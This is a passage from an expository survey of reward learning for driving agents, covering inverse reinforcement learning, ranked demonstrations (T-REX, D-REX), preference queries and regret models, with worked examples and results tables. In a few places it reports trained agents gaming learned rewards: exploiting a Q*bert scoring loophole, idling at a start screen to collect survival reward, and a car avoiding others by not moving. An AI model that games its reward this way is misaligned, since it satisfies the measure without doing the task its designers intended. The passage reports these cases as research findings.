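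| Expert, 45° | 25% | 54% | 21% |
| Learned, 90° | 11% | 1% | 88% |
| Expert, 90° | 29% | 0% | 71% |

Without a target, the car was hesitant and matched none of the three experts. Setting a target clearly changed its driving style, although at 90 degrees the car avoided inconveniencing others mainly by not moving.

The contribution of the demonstrations is less clear. The experts learned directly from the designer's two scores, and at 0 and 45 degrees they arrived more often than the cars that learned from demonstrations. Koev argues that the 45-degree car crashed less than its expert because it learned skills from all three styles, but the two-point difference is within the variation between runs. If a designer can already write both scores, training on them directly is a strong alternative.

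The thesis does not test transfer, since the learned cars drove at the same kind of intersection as the experts. Koev planned to add malicious drivers to the mixture but ran out of time, so it is unknown whether the target would keep their behaviour out of the reward.

### Telling the car instead

A passenger who says "I'm late for work" gives information about the reward without driving at all. Drive My Way, a system by Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive My Way*, turns such instructions into the weights of a reward:

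R = w_s × safety + w_e × efficiency + w_c × comfort

During training, a large language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, then proposes the three weights, a preferred speed, and thresholds for safety and comfort. Experts review the proposals. Reinforcement learning then adjusts a driving model that takes camera images and text as input, so it learns to respond to instructions by itself.

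The weights can change which manoeuvre is best. Suppose that overtaking a parked van now scores 0 for safety and 1 for efficiency, waiting scores 1 and 0.3, and comfort is the same for both. If safety and efficiency are both weighted 0.35, waiting scores higher, by 0.455 to 0.35. If safety is weighted 0.2 and efficiency 0.6, overtaking scores higher, by 0.6 to 0.38.

Wang and colleagues compared this with a version whose three weights were fixed, so that instructions changed only the thresholds for safety and comfort:

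| Weights | Instruction | Average speed | Travel time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Aggressive | 7.86 m/s | 19.7 s | 71.0% |
| Fixed | Conservative | 7.75 m/s | 22.5 s | 71.1% |
| Adjusted | Aggressive | 7.72 m/s | 26.9 s | 67.4% |
| Adjusted | Conservative | 6.18 m/s | 47.4 s | 71.6% |

Adjusting both the weights and the preferred speed made the styles much easier to tell apart, mostly because the conservative car slowed down. The aggressive car's average speed was no higher than before. It did better on the benchmark's efficiency score but succeeded less often.

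Stating a driving style has practical advantages over inferring it. A stated style works before the passenger has driven at all, it can change from one trip to the next, and an engineer can read the weights. It also avoids confusing a preference with something that happened to accompany it in the recordings. An earlier system by Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, lets users set the weights for speed, comfort, efficiency and aggressiveness while the car is driving. Its penalties for collisions and leaving the road stay the same regardless, which seems a sensible precaution.

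A passenger who says "I'm late" doesn't specify how much extra risk they would accept. Drive My Way relies on the language model and the reviewers to set that amount, whereas the personal rewards from Highway 101 are estimates of such trade-offs based on what each driver did. People could also indicate a style by comparing drives, as in the Gran Turismo 7 case below.

Drive My Way learns long-term habits from behaviour. Thirty people filled in a questionnaire and drove 20 simulated scenarios. The system learned to link each written profile to that person's driving, then was rewarded for driving as that person had. For two drivers left out of training, a classifier put the system's drives in the right style group 83 per cent of the time, compared with 25 and 33 per cent for the method of Surmann and colleagues. But Wang and colleagues calculated that method's weights from driving statistics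 instead of letting the drivers choose them, so the comparison doesn't test how well people can state their own preferences. All the tests took place in a simulator.

An instruction can also adjust only the terms already in the reward. Terms for safety, efficiency and comfort don't cover police cars or a favourite lane. A driver who slows down for police may never think to mention it, but recordings could reveal the habit.

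## Ranked demonstrations and doing better than the demonstrator

Recordings include a driver's bad habits as well as the good ones, and most of the methods described so far try to match both. Syed and Schapire's car drove better than its deliberately bad demonstrator only because they told the algorithm which features were good and which were bad. Ranking the demonstrations from worst to best can supply some of the same information, and the person who ranks them doesn't have to drive well.

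### Three drives in order

Suppose a novice wants to keep right but keeps drifting out of the lane. In three drives of 100 steps each, the novice spends 20, 40 and 60 steps in the right lane, and ranks the drives in that order from worst to best. A car that clones the best drive will spend about 60 steps in the right lane. A car that learns from that drive by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning will do the same, because this method matches the drive's feature totals.

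A reward of w per right-lane step gives the three drives totals of 20w, 40w and 60w. These totals match the ranking only if w is positive. A car that maximises this reward then stays in the right lane for all 100 steps, longer than in any demonstration.

A ranking can show that more of something is better without showing how much is too much. If the novice ranks drives at 20, 25 and 30 metres per second from worst to best, the order fits both a driver who always wants to go faster and one whose ideal speed is 32. The ranking also doesn't show whether the driver prefers being in the lane or being near the guard rail, because on that road the number of steps near the rail rises too, from 20 to 60.

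### T-REX

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, turned this idea into a method called trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation (T-REX):

1. Rank a small set of demonstrations from worst to best.
2. Train a reward network on pairs of clips, using the Bradley–Terry penalty, so that the clip from the better run gets the higher total.
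3. Freeze the network and train a new policy on its rewards.

Step 2 needs no practice runs and no record of the demonstrator's actions. But 12 demonstrations give only 66 pairs, which is very little for a network that takes images as input. For most of their video games, Brown and colleagues therefore took 6,000 pairs of clips from the runs, with each clip 50 to 100 observations long. Some labels are wrong because a poor run can contain a good stretch. They also chose the pairs so that the clip from the better run never starts earlier in the game than the other clip. This rule worked better than choosing clips at random, perhaps because it favours rewards that rise as the game progresses.

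They tested T-REX on eight Atari games. Partly trained software agents supplied the demonstrations, and the researchers ranked them by true score, which they hid from the network. In a second test, crowd workers watched pairs of videos and chose the better run:

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Crowd workers' accuracy | T-REX, crowd ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
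| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 3 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games when trained on the true ranking and in five when trained on the crowd's ranking. These scores come from the best of three training runs, so a typical run would probably do worse.

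Enduro, a racing game, is the closest of the eight games to driving. With the true ranking, T-REX scored seven times as much as the best demonstration, but only after the researchers replaced short clips with whole runs, sped up by skipping frames. With the crowd's ranking, which was not much better than guessing, it scored almost nothing.

T-REX failed at the game Hero even with a correct ranking. In Hero, the player has to find a way through a maze while rescuing people and destroying enemies. When Brown and colleagues used demonstrations by human novices, T-REX also failed at Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman, which combine mazes with several objectives, but it beat the best novice at Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball.

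A high score doesn't prove that the network learned the goal. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner, which was enough for the new policy to lose by less than the demonstrator did. In Q*bert, the learned reward tracked the true score poorly, yet the new policy learned to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration showed.

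The robot tests give a better idea of how far T-REX can extrapolate. The simulated half-cheetah's task was to run forward as fast as possible. The best run in the weakest set of demonstrations covered 12.5 units. T-REX reached 46.9, while training on the true reward reached 199. The demonstrator crawled, and T-REX produced a faster crawl instead of an upright run. The four-legged ant, trained on the better of its two sets of demonstrations, covered only 7.3 units, compared with 54.6 for the best demonstration.

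### Rankings from added noise

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced disturbance-based reward extrapolation (D-REX), which needs no human rankings. D-REX first clones the demonstrator, then runs the clone with different amounts of noise, replacing its chosen action with a random one in a fraction ε of the steps. It ranks runs with less noise above runs with more, and T-REX then learns a reward function from these rankings.

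If the clone picks the best action with probability β and there are many actions to choose from, the chance of a mistake at each step is about

1 − β(1 − ε)

If random steps count as mistakes, a clone that is right 80 per cent of the time makes mistakes on 20 per cent of steps without noise, 60 per cent when half the steps are random and 100 per cent when all of them are. More mistakes usually mean a worse run, so runs with less noise are ranked higher. On a three-lane road, noise might reduce a clone's time in the right lane from 60 steps to about 33, so a reward learned from the ranking would be positive for that lane.

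Noise also disrupts consistent bad habits. If the driver always follows too closely, the noisier runs will probably show less of this behaviour, so the ranking favours it and the new policy may follow too closely even more often. D-REX can correct a driver's random lapses, but it cannot identify a steady habit as a fault. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) raises a related objection, that performance may not fall steadily as noise increases in more complex tasks.

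For each Atari game, Brown and colleagues turned 10 demonstrations into 100 ranked runs at five noise levels. They also trained agents on a much simpler reward of one point for every step survived:

| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | One point per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
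| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in every game except Pong, though in Q*bert it exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. It also beat the best demonstration on two simulated robots, by 77 per cent on a one-legged hopper and 418 per cent on the half-cheetah.

Staying alive was enough to beat the best demonstration in three of the seven games, so D-REX's success in those games may come partly from a reward for survival. Such a reward can't explain its success in Enduro or Seaquest, where an agent can survive indefinitely by doing nothing.

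Brown and colleagues also had to add a little knowledge of their own, because the learned reward often gave the agent a small positive amount just for staying alive, and some agents sat at the start screen collecting it. They fixed this by adding four runs of doing nothing, ranked below all the others. For a car, ranking inaction last would be a bad assumption whenever it should wait.

### When improvement is certain

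Brown and colleagues prove that the new policy will beat the demonstrator if

J* − J_D > ε_Φ + 2e / (1 − γ)

Here J* is the highest expected total reward that any policy can earn, J_D is the demonstrator's average total reward, γ is the discount factor, and e is the largest error in the learned reward for any state. The term ε_Φ is the largest difference in any feature's expected total between the new policy and the best one.

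With a discount factor of 0.99 and a largest error e of 0.01, the last term is 2. A demonstrator who falls 10 points short of the best total leaves room for a guaranteed improvement, but one who falls 1 point short does not. Nobody can calculate e from the demonstrations alone, because it covers every state, including those missing from the demonstrations.

Brown and colleagues also show that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison drawn at random from all possible ones eliminates about half of the remaining wrong weights, so seven eliminate 99 per cent. They acknowledge that such random draws are infeasible in practice.

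### Better driving and new roads

In all these tests, the new policy played the demonstrator's game or controlled the demonstrator's robot. Doing better than the demonstrator there requires a reward that is right about behaviour nobody demonstrated, but it is only weak evidence that the reward will also be right in surroundings nobody demonstrated, which transfer requires. For example, a reward for being near the guard rail extrapolates perfectly from the novice's three drives to 100 steps in the right lane, but fails on a road with the rail on the left.

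Rankings can still help with some changes to the environment. A driver who never leaves the right lane doesn't show whether the middle lane is better than the verge. If someone ranks a right-lane drive above a middle-lane drive, and that above a drive on the verge, the car can choose the middle lane when roadworks close the right one. Brown and colleagues make the same argument with an abstract example, but they didn't test it on a changed environment.

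### Fresh agents on a frozen reward

A learned reward can fail even when the environment stays the same. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained reward networks on comparisons while an agent trained on the learned rewards. They then froze each reward and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

In the half-cheetah test, the researchers learned each reward from 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, with answers simulated from the true reward. They varied the original agent's training from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, learned ten rewards at each setting, and trained five fresh agents on each reward. The fresh agents performed worse when the original agent had trained for longer, even though the original agent itself had improved.

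McKinney and colleagues suggest that a skilled agent produces mostly good clips, so the comparisons include little of the poor behaviour that every fresh agent starts with. Their data fit this explanation, though they didn't test it separately. T-REX and D-REX may be less affected because their training data include bad runs by design. Both methods normally train a fresh agent on a frozen reward, so their Atari scores show that this can work.

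A second experiment used a 20 by 20 grid split by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earns reward for staying in the inside half, so the data contain few visits to the outside half, and the network's rewards there can be wrong. The researchers calculated each fresh agent's policy directly, so unlucky training can't explain bad results. With a single reward network, some fresh agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with scores near zero. With the average reward from five separately trained networks, every fresh agent did at least as well as its original. Averaging helps because the networks tend to make different mistakes in places with little data.

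### New game levels

Procedurally generated games create new levels automatically, so they are a convenient test of transfer. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* contains 16 such games. *Assessing Generalization in Reward Learning*, by Makiievskyi, Zhou and Chiswick, tried T-REX on four of them: Coinrun, Fruitbot, Starpilot and Bigfish. The three did this work at the 2020 AI Safety Camp, a programme for early-career researchers.

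For each game, the team generated 2,000 demonstrations, each on a different level, using agents of varying skill. They kept 500 for testing and trained reward networks on between 9 and 1,000 of the others, with five runs for each training set size. The networks were fairly accurate at choosing the better of two clips. But the correlation between learned and true reward was erratic and sometimes strongly negative, and the few policies trained on the learned rewards played very badly. The team published no final scores.

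Plots of the learned reward over time suggested one reason, which is that the networks seemed to reward elapsed time. The reward was negative early in a run and then rose, whatever was happening in the game. T-REX's rule that the better clip never starts earlier than the worse one would encourage this, if the team's version kept that rule. In Coinrun, taking the coin ends the level, so an agent rewarded for elapsed time would do better to leave the coin alone.

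Makiievskyi and colleagues doubted that T-REX learns much more than survival, even in its original tests. Their doubt goes too far for Enduro and Seaquest, because the survival reward did so badly in those games.

The team then trained the networks on the true reward of each clip instead of the ranking of whole runs. This worked much better, which suggests that wrongly labelled clips caused part of the problem. But the learned reward still did not fall when the player in Fruitbot picked up something other than fruit, which loses points in the game. Adding more bad runs to the training data made no difference in early tests.

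This is weak evidence about transfer. The project log describes unfinished work that may contain a coding error. The team also had no solid results from a comparison with fixed levels, so the rewards might have done just as badly on familiar levels. A thousand levels may also be too few, since in the experiments behind OpenAI's *The generalization challenge*, agents trained on the true reward still overfitted with 16,000 levels of Coinrun.

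### Newer attempts at transfer

Learned rewards can rely on features that merely accompanied what the person wanted, and this problem remains open in 2026. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) attempt to solve it in *GIFT* by using a language model to compare preferred with non-preferred behaviour and infer the person's intent. The system then matches each new situation to a training situation that is equivalent for that intent, and uses that situation's reward. For example, a car might treat a speed camera like a police car because both can lead to a fine.

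In four simulated tabletop tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, this approach did better than matching situations by appearance or general meaning. It could also break the tie between the lane and the rail, since a language model may have learned that drivers rarely care about rails. But if the model infers the wrong intent, the system will repeat the mistake in every new environment.

Another approach is to collect evidence from more environments. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) presents a method that takes several rewards still consistent with a person's answers, trains a policy for each, and asks the person to compare the results in newly designed environments. In grid worlds and in route planning on OpenStreetMap, the learned rewards generalised better to new environments than those of earlier methods. However, training a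 policy for every candidate reward is slow, and would be slower in a realistic driving simulator.

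## Combining demonstrations with questions about which drive is better

T-REX learns from rankings of previously recorded runs. Software can instead generate two new drives and have the driver pick the better one, choosing the pair so that the answer gives information about the driver's preferences that the recordings didn't. Several studies of this idea use Driver, a simple two-dimensional highway simulator. Its reward is a weighted sum of features for the car's position within its lane, speed, heading and distance to other cars, and the learner has to find the weights.

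### DemPref

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, introduced a method called DemPref. It gives a probability to every possible list of weights instead of settling on one:

1. Treat all weight lists of length 1 or less as equally probable.
2. Collect demonstrations, and raise the probability of weights that give them a high reward.
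3. Generate two drives and ask the person which is better.
4. Multiply the probability of each weight list by the probability it gave to the person's answer. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1, then go back to step 3.

Step 2 makes the probability of a weight list w proportional to exp(β w · Φ), where Φ contains the feature totals of all the demonstrations and β reflects how much to trust the demonstrator. Step 4 uses the Bradley–Terry model.

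A demonstration gives information about all the weights at once, but people may drive badly, or not the way they want the car to drive. Palan and colleagues cite a study in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive less aggressively than they did. A comparison is easier to give, but its answer contains at most one bit of information, as Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*.

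Palan and colleagues first tested DemPref with simulated people whose true weights they knew. With one demonstration, 10 questions gave weights as close to the true ones as 30 questions without a demonstration on Driver, 35 in a lunar-landing game and 20 on a simulated robot arm. Using three demonstrations instead of one helped on Driver, but only for about the first ten questions. On the arm, it slowed learning, probably because the demonstrations were poor and made the learner too confident in the wrong weights.

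Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Each used both ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with five demonstrations and DemPref with one demonstration and 15 questions. They significantly preferred DemPref and the robot behaviour it produced. In one of the test layouts, the obstacle was closer to the robot than in training. Several of the rewards learned from demonstrations alone put so much weight on avoiding the obstacle that the robot didn't try to reach the goal. This happened much less often with DemPref.

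This is encouraging for transfer, but many participants struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard, which put the method with five demonstrations at a disadvantage. The gap might be smaller for driving, which most people do well. Participants also didn't find DemPref any easier to use, and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question.

### One answer about the guard rail

In the guard-rail example, the demonstrations fit a reward for being in the right lane, a reward for being near the rail, and an even mix of the two. Suppose the learner assigns these three equal probability. It then shows the driver a road with the rail on the left, and the driver prefers one step in the right lane, away from the rail, to one step in the left lane beside it.

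| Reward function | Probability before | Probability it gave the answer | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right lane | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Near the rail | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Half each | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

The products add up to 0.5, so dividing each by 0.5 gives the last column. The lane reward is now nearly three times as probable as the rail reward.

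Another demonstration or comparison from the old road would leave all three at a third each, because they all give it the same probability. The answer in the table is informative because the lane and the rail are on opposite sides. The driver can give that answer without driving there.

More demonstrations from the old road could even mislead DemPref, because it considers all weight lists up to length 1. A weight of 1 on the lane alone gives a 100-step demonstration a total of 100. Weights of 0.71 on both the lane and the rail also have length 1, but give a total of about 141. With β at 0.02, Bıyık and colleagues' usual value, one demonstration makes the mixture 2.3 times as probable as the lane alone, and ten make it about 4,000 times as probable. This happens because the limit on length allows a mixture a higher total, not because of anything the driver did.

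### Choosing the next question

DemPref originally chose questions by "volume removal", which in effect looks for pairs where either answer is equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues show that this rule has an embarrassing flaw, which is that showing the same drive twice counts as a perfect question. They recommend maximising the expected information instead:

information = H(answer) − average of H(answer | weights)

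H is entropy in bits. It is 1 when two answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the weights, averaged over the possible weights. A good question is therefore one whose answer the learner can't predict but the person can give easily.

For the three guard-rail rewards at a third each, the formula gives:

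| Question | Learner's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same drive twice | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Old road: ten steps in the right lane, or ten in the left | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Rail on the left: one step in the right lane, or one in the left | 1 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Rail on the left: ten steps in the right lane, or ten in the left | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Volume removal does not distinguish the first question from the last two. The table also shows that longer clips are useful, because a preference that is faint over one step becomes obvious over ten.

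In simulations on Driver and three other tasks, the learner found the true weights faster when it chose questions by expected information than by volume removal. Fifteen people who answered both kinds of question on Driver found those chosen by expected information easier and preferred the resulting drive. The formula can also be used to decide when to stop, which is when no remaining question would be informative enough to justify the person's time or other resources it uses.

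Bıyık and colleagues also argue that demonstrations should come before questions, because a demonstration provides the same information whenever it arrives, while the learner can choose better questions once it has some information. Their proof is convincing for a single question but less so for a series, because the learner picks each question without planning ahead, and the best next question isn't always the start of the best series. Starting with demonstrations still seems like good practical advice.

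Informative questions can be absurd. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) show one from Driver in which the user chooses between a car that repeatedly crashes into another vehicle and one that leaves the road and reverses. They make the choices more realistic by pairing drives that are each the best possible under some fairly probable set of weights.

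*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) describes a method that asks questions during the drive and values each one by how much the answer should improve the driving. In the guard rail example, while the rail is on the right, the lane reward and the rail reward both keep the car on the right, so asking which is correct would not change the driving. When the rail moves to the left, the two rewards lead to different lanes and the question becomes worth asking. This only works if both rewards are among the candidates learned in training.

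They tested it with 22 people on another highway simulator, where each question offered two actions, such as slowing down or moving right to overtake. For people who cared most about their lane, the car spent 56 per cent of the time in the preferred lane, compared with 51 and 47 per cent for two simpler ways of choosing questions. Those differences are well within the margin of error. The result for speed is clearer, as the car's average speed differed from the preferred speed by 8 per cent, compared with 15 and 11 per cent.

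### Asking which feature mattered

People can often say why they prefer one drive to another. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) also asked, for each comparison, which feature was most responsible for the choice. Their reward had seven features: distance from the lane centre, distance from the road edge, heading, distance to other cars, speed, being in the right lane, and not reversing. The right-lane feature lets the reward represent a preference for keeping right, which distance from the nearest lane centre can't do because it is the same in the middle of every lane.

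Their model assumes that people usually name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward:

P(feature k) = exp(β wₖ |Φₖ(A) − Φₖ(B)|) / (the sum of the same expression over all features)

Here wₖ is the feature's weight, and Φₖ(A) and Φₖ(B) are its totals in the two drives.

This kind of question can separate the lane from the rail even on the old road. Suppose the driver prefers ten steps in the right lane to ten in the left, and says that the lane was the reason. With β at 1, that explanation has a probability above 99.99 per cent under the lane reward, almost zero under the rail reward, and 50 per cent under the even split. The probabilities of the three rewards move from a third each to about 0.67, 0 and 0.33, although the choice itself provided no information. This works only if the rail is on the list of features and the driver knows their own reasons, and someone who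 has always driven beside a rail may never have thought about it.

In simulations with 20 different sets of true weights, the extra question led to more accurate rewards, even when the simulated people made mistakes. Basu and colleagues also found in a small pilot that people made more consistent comparisons when they had to explain them. The fitted value of β for comparisons was 5.65 with the extra question and 1.6 without it. If the rewards of two drives differ by one point, people with these values would choose the better drive 99.6 per cent and 83 per cent of the time, respectively. The greater consistency may be partly because the method picked pairs that differed in only a few features, which are easier to compare.

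Letting simulated people skip the explanation when they were unsure also helped. Oddly, performance fell sharply when the software accounted for possible skips when choosing its questions. Basu and colleagues suspect that volume removal, which they also used, works badly with that model of skipping.

Ten students with driving experience then answered 20 questions of each type. In ten test situations, they chose the drive produced by the reward learned with explanations 74 per cent of the time. This is a good result for a small study, but each question with an explanation requires two answers, so it might have been fairer to allow more plain questions. Basu and colleagues don't report whether the right-lane weight became more accurate.

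### Adding a feature that nobody wrote

All of these methods depend on a list of features, and on Driver the usual list may be too short to capture personal style. Katz and colleagues kept four hand-written features and added a fifth, the output of a small neural network. The network takes the car's position across the road, its speed, its heading and its distance from the other car. Training adjusts the network and the feature weights together to predict which drive the person chose.

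Fifteen licensed drivers answered 100 questions each for training, then 75 more as a test. The learned feature improved test accuracy for 14 of them, by 2 to 21 per cent. The exception was the person whose answers the hand-written features already predicted best. The best drives for different people were almost identical with only the hand-written features, but varied more with the learned feature. All the drives produced with the learned feature stayed on the road and avoided collisions, except the one for the person whose accuracy did not improve.

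Katz and colleagues plotted one person's learned feature to see what it rewarded. Its value was high when the car pointed straight down the road and low near the other vehicle or off the road. It was highest just to the left of the other vehicle, which they interpret as a wish to keep up with traffic.

Another interpretation is possible because the other car made the same move, from the right lane to the middle, in every question. The network has no input for which side that car is on, so it can't represent "to the left of the other car". It can only learn to favour a position on the road at a certain distance from the car. If the other car were in the left lane, the feature might still favour the left. This is the guard-rail problem again, and the test questions couldn't reveal it because they used the same traffic.

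The network's output always lies between −1 and 1, which should limit the size of its errors on unfamiliar roads. A strange input, such as the distance to a car that isn't there, can still produce the wrong reward, but it can't produce an enormous one.

### Judging a drive by its mistakes

Most of these methods assume that people compare the total rewards of two clips. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people are more likely to judge how far each clip falls short of the best available driving. They call this shortfall regret:

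regret = Σ [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)]

V*(s_t) is the highest total reward the car can expect from the state at step t, and Q*(s_t, a_t) is the highest it can expect after taking the action in the clip. If that action is optimal, the two values are equal and the step adds nothing to the sum. The probability of preferring a clip depends on the difference in regret between the two clips, just as it depends on the difference in total reward under Bradley–Terry.

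Suppose a car in the right lane is approaching a stationary lorry, with a reward of 1 for each step in the right lane and minus 50 for a crash. In clip A, the car stays in the lane for three steps and ends up too close to stop. In clip B, it spends three steps passing the lorry in the middle lane, with ten steps in the right lane still to come. The rewards within the clips total 3 for A and 0 for B, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will choose A 95 per cent of the time. From the start, the car can earn at most 10 points, by passing the lorry. Clip B has a regret of 0, while clip A has a regret of 10 − (3 − 50) = 57. The regret model predicts that practically everyone will choose B, which is surely right.

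To test the idea, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game with known rewards, described as sums of money, and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. The average prediction penalty was 0.57 under the regret model and 0.62 under the total-reward model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The regret model also led to near-perfect policies more often with small samples of these answers, though both models always did with larger samples.

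They also prove that, given unlimited comparisons, answers that follow regret identify a reward with the same best policies as the true one, but answers that follow total reward may not. For example, adding 2 to a reward of minus 1 per step changes the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the answers predicted from total reward stay the same. But the car now earns a point per step and has no reason to arrive. The theorem doesn't solve the guard-rail problem, because it covers only the environment in the questions. On the old road, the lane reward and the rail reward give every clip the same regret.

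*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), from the same research group, explains why methods that assume people judge by total reward work so well even if people actually judge by regret. In that case, the software learns the negative of each step's regret. This number is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for the others, so a car that maximises it drives correctly despite the wrong assumption. In practice the learned numbers contain errors, and even small ones can make an agent finish a task too early or avoid finishing it at all.

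The regret of an action depends on where that action leads, so a reward learned this way can fail to transfer to settings where actions have different effects, like the action-based reward in the three-state example of Fu and colleagues. This can happen even if the person's answers were perfectly consistent.

The regret model's weakness is that it assumes people can recognise the best driving when they see it. Knox and colleagues accept that the model doesn't describe everyone. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried changing how people answer instead of changing the model. Training people to judge by either total reward or regret worked well in the task they trained on, but when they had to apply the training to a new task, it failed for one of the models, possibly because the process was tiring. Rewording the question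 was easier but had a significant effect only in some cases.

For the guard rail, a designer can avoid much of the disagreement between total reward and regret by choosing the clips carefully. The two predict the same answers if both steps come from one two-lane road with the rail on the left and the car can change lanes in a single step. If the right-lane step instead comes from a road with no rail, a driver who only wants to be near a rail can't do any better on that road. Neither that step nor the step beside the rail on the other road then has any regret, so this driver would choose between them at random. An answer in favour of the right lane would then raise the probability of the lane reward from 0.33 to only 0.42, instead of 0.49.

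## Fast, aggressive and timid driving in Gran Turismo 7

People comparing two drives sometimes pick the worse one by accident, or for a reason the reward's features can't express. The usual training penalty keeps pulling the reward toward such answers. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) propose a penalty on which these answers have little effect. They tested it in Gran Turismo 7, a PlayStation racing game with realistic car physics, by learning separate rewards for fast, aggressive and timid driving.

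### Scoring a reward by how it ranks drives

The trajectory alignment coefficient (TAC) measures how well a reward function agrees with a set of comparisons. Let P be the number of pairs in which the preferred drive has the higher total reward, and Q the number in which the other drive does. If there are no ties,

TAC = (P − Q) / (P + Q)

A score of 1 means the reward agrees with every comparison, -1 means it agrees with none, and random guessing scores about 0.

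*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with an example in which a car drives safely, stays parked or crashes, for total rewards of 10, 0 and −50. A fourth option is a gamble with a 90% chance of safe driving and a 10% chance of a crash. Its expected total is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Someone who would rather stay parked disagrees with the reward on one of the six pairs, which gives a TAC of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

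Multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change the TAC, and neither does potential-based shaping if the drives start from the same situations. A perfect TAC therefore can't rule out a shaped reward like the one in Fu and colleagues' three-state example. It also can't distinguish the lane reward from the rail reward on the old road.

A high TAC doesn't guarantee good behaviour in the original environment either. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights by hand for a lunar-landing game, and showed six of them the TAC as they worked. Agents trained on those six practitioners' rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time on average, compared with 20 per cent for the other five. But one reward with a TAC of 0.68 produced an agent that never landed on the pad, while another with a TAC of 0.62 produced one that always did.

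The number of comparisons matters too. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) used TAC to screen rewards written by a language model. TAC needed about 100 comparisons before it was clearly better than chance at predicting which trained agents a second model would prefer.

### One wrong label

TAC counts pairs, so a small change in a weight usually leaves it unchanged. Training needs a score that responds to small changes, so Soft-TAC replaces the count with a smooth curve. If d is the total reward of the preferred drive minus that of the other drive, the penalty for the pair is

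1 − tanh(d)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The penalty is close to 0 when the reward strongly agrees with the answer, 1 when the totals are equal, and close to 2 when the reward strongly disagrees. The usual Bradley–Terry penalty, cross-entropy, keeps growing as the disagreement grows.

Muslimani and colleagues show the difference with five items whose only feature has the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The reward is w times the feature, and training has to find w. Four correct comparisons prefer 1 to 0, 2 to 1, 3 to 2 and 4 to 3. A fifth, mislabelled, prefers 2 to 4. The slope of each penalty determines how strongly a comparison pulls w up or down:

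| Value of w | Cross-entropy: pull up from the four correct pairs | Cross-entropy: pull down from the wrong pair | Soft-TAC: pull up from the four correct pairs | Soft-TAC: pull down from the wrong pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.46 | 3.15 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.76 | 1.68 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 1.96 | 0.28 | 0.003 |

Under cross-entropy, the wrong pair pushes w down more strongly as w rises, until it balances the upward push from the correct pairs at about 0.53. Under Soft-TAC, the wrong pair's effect weakens faster than that of the correct pairs, so w keeps rising. In the researchers' own run, w reached about 2.3 after 40 passes through the data.

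They also prove that wrong labels don't change which reward minimises Soft-TAC if the labels aren't wrong too often and some reward fits all the correct ones. The proof is for the limit where the curve becomes infinitely steep, but the experiments used a steepness of 1.

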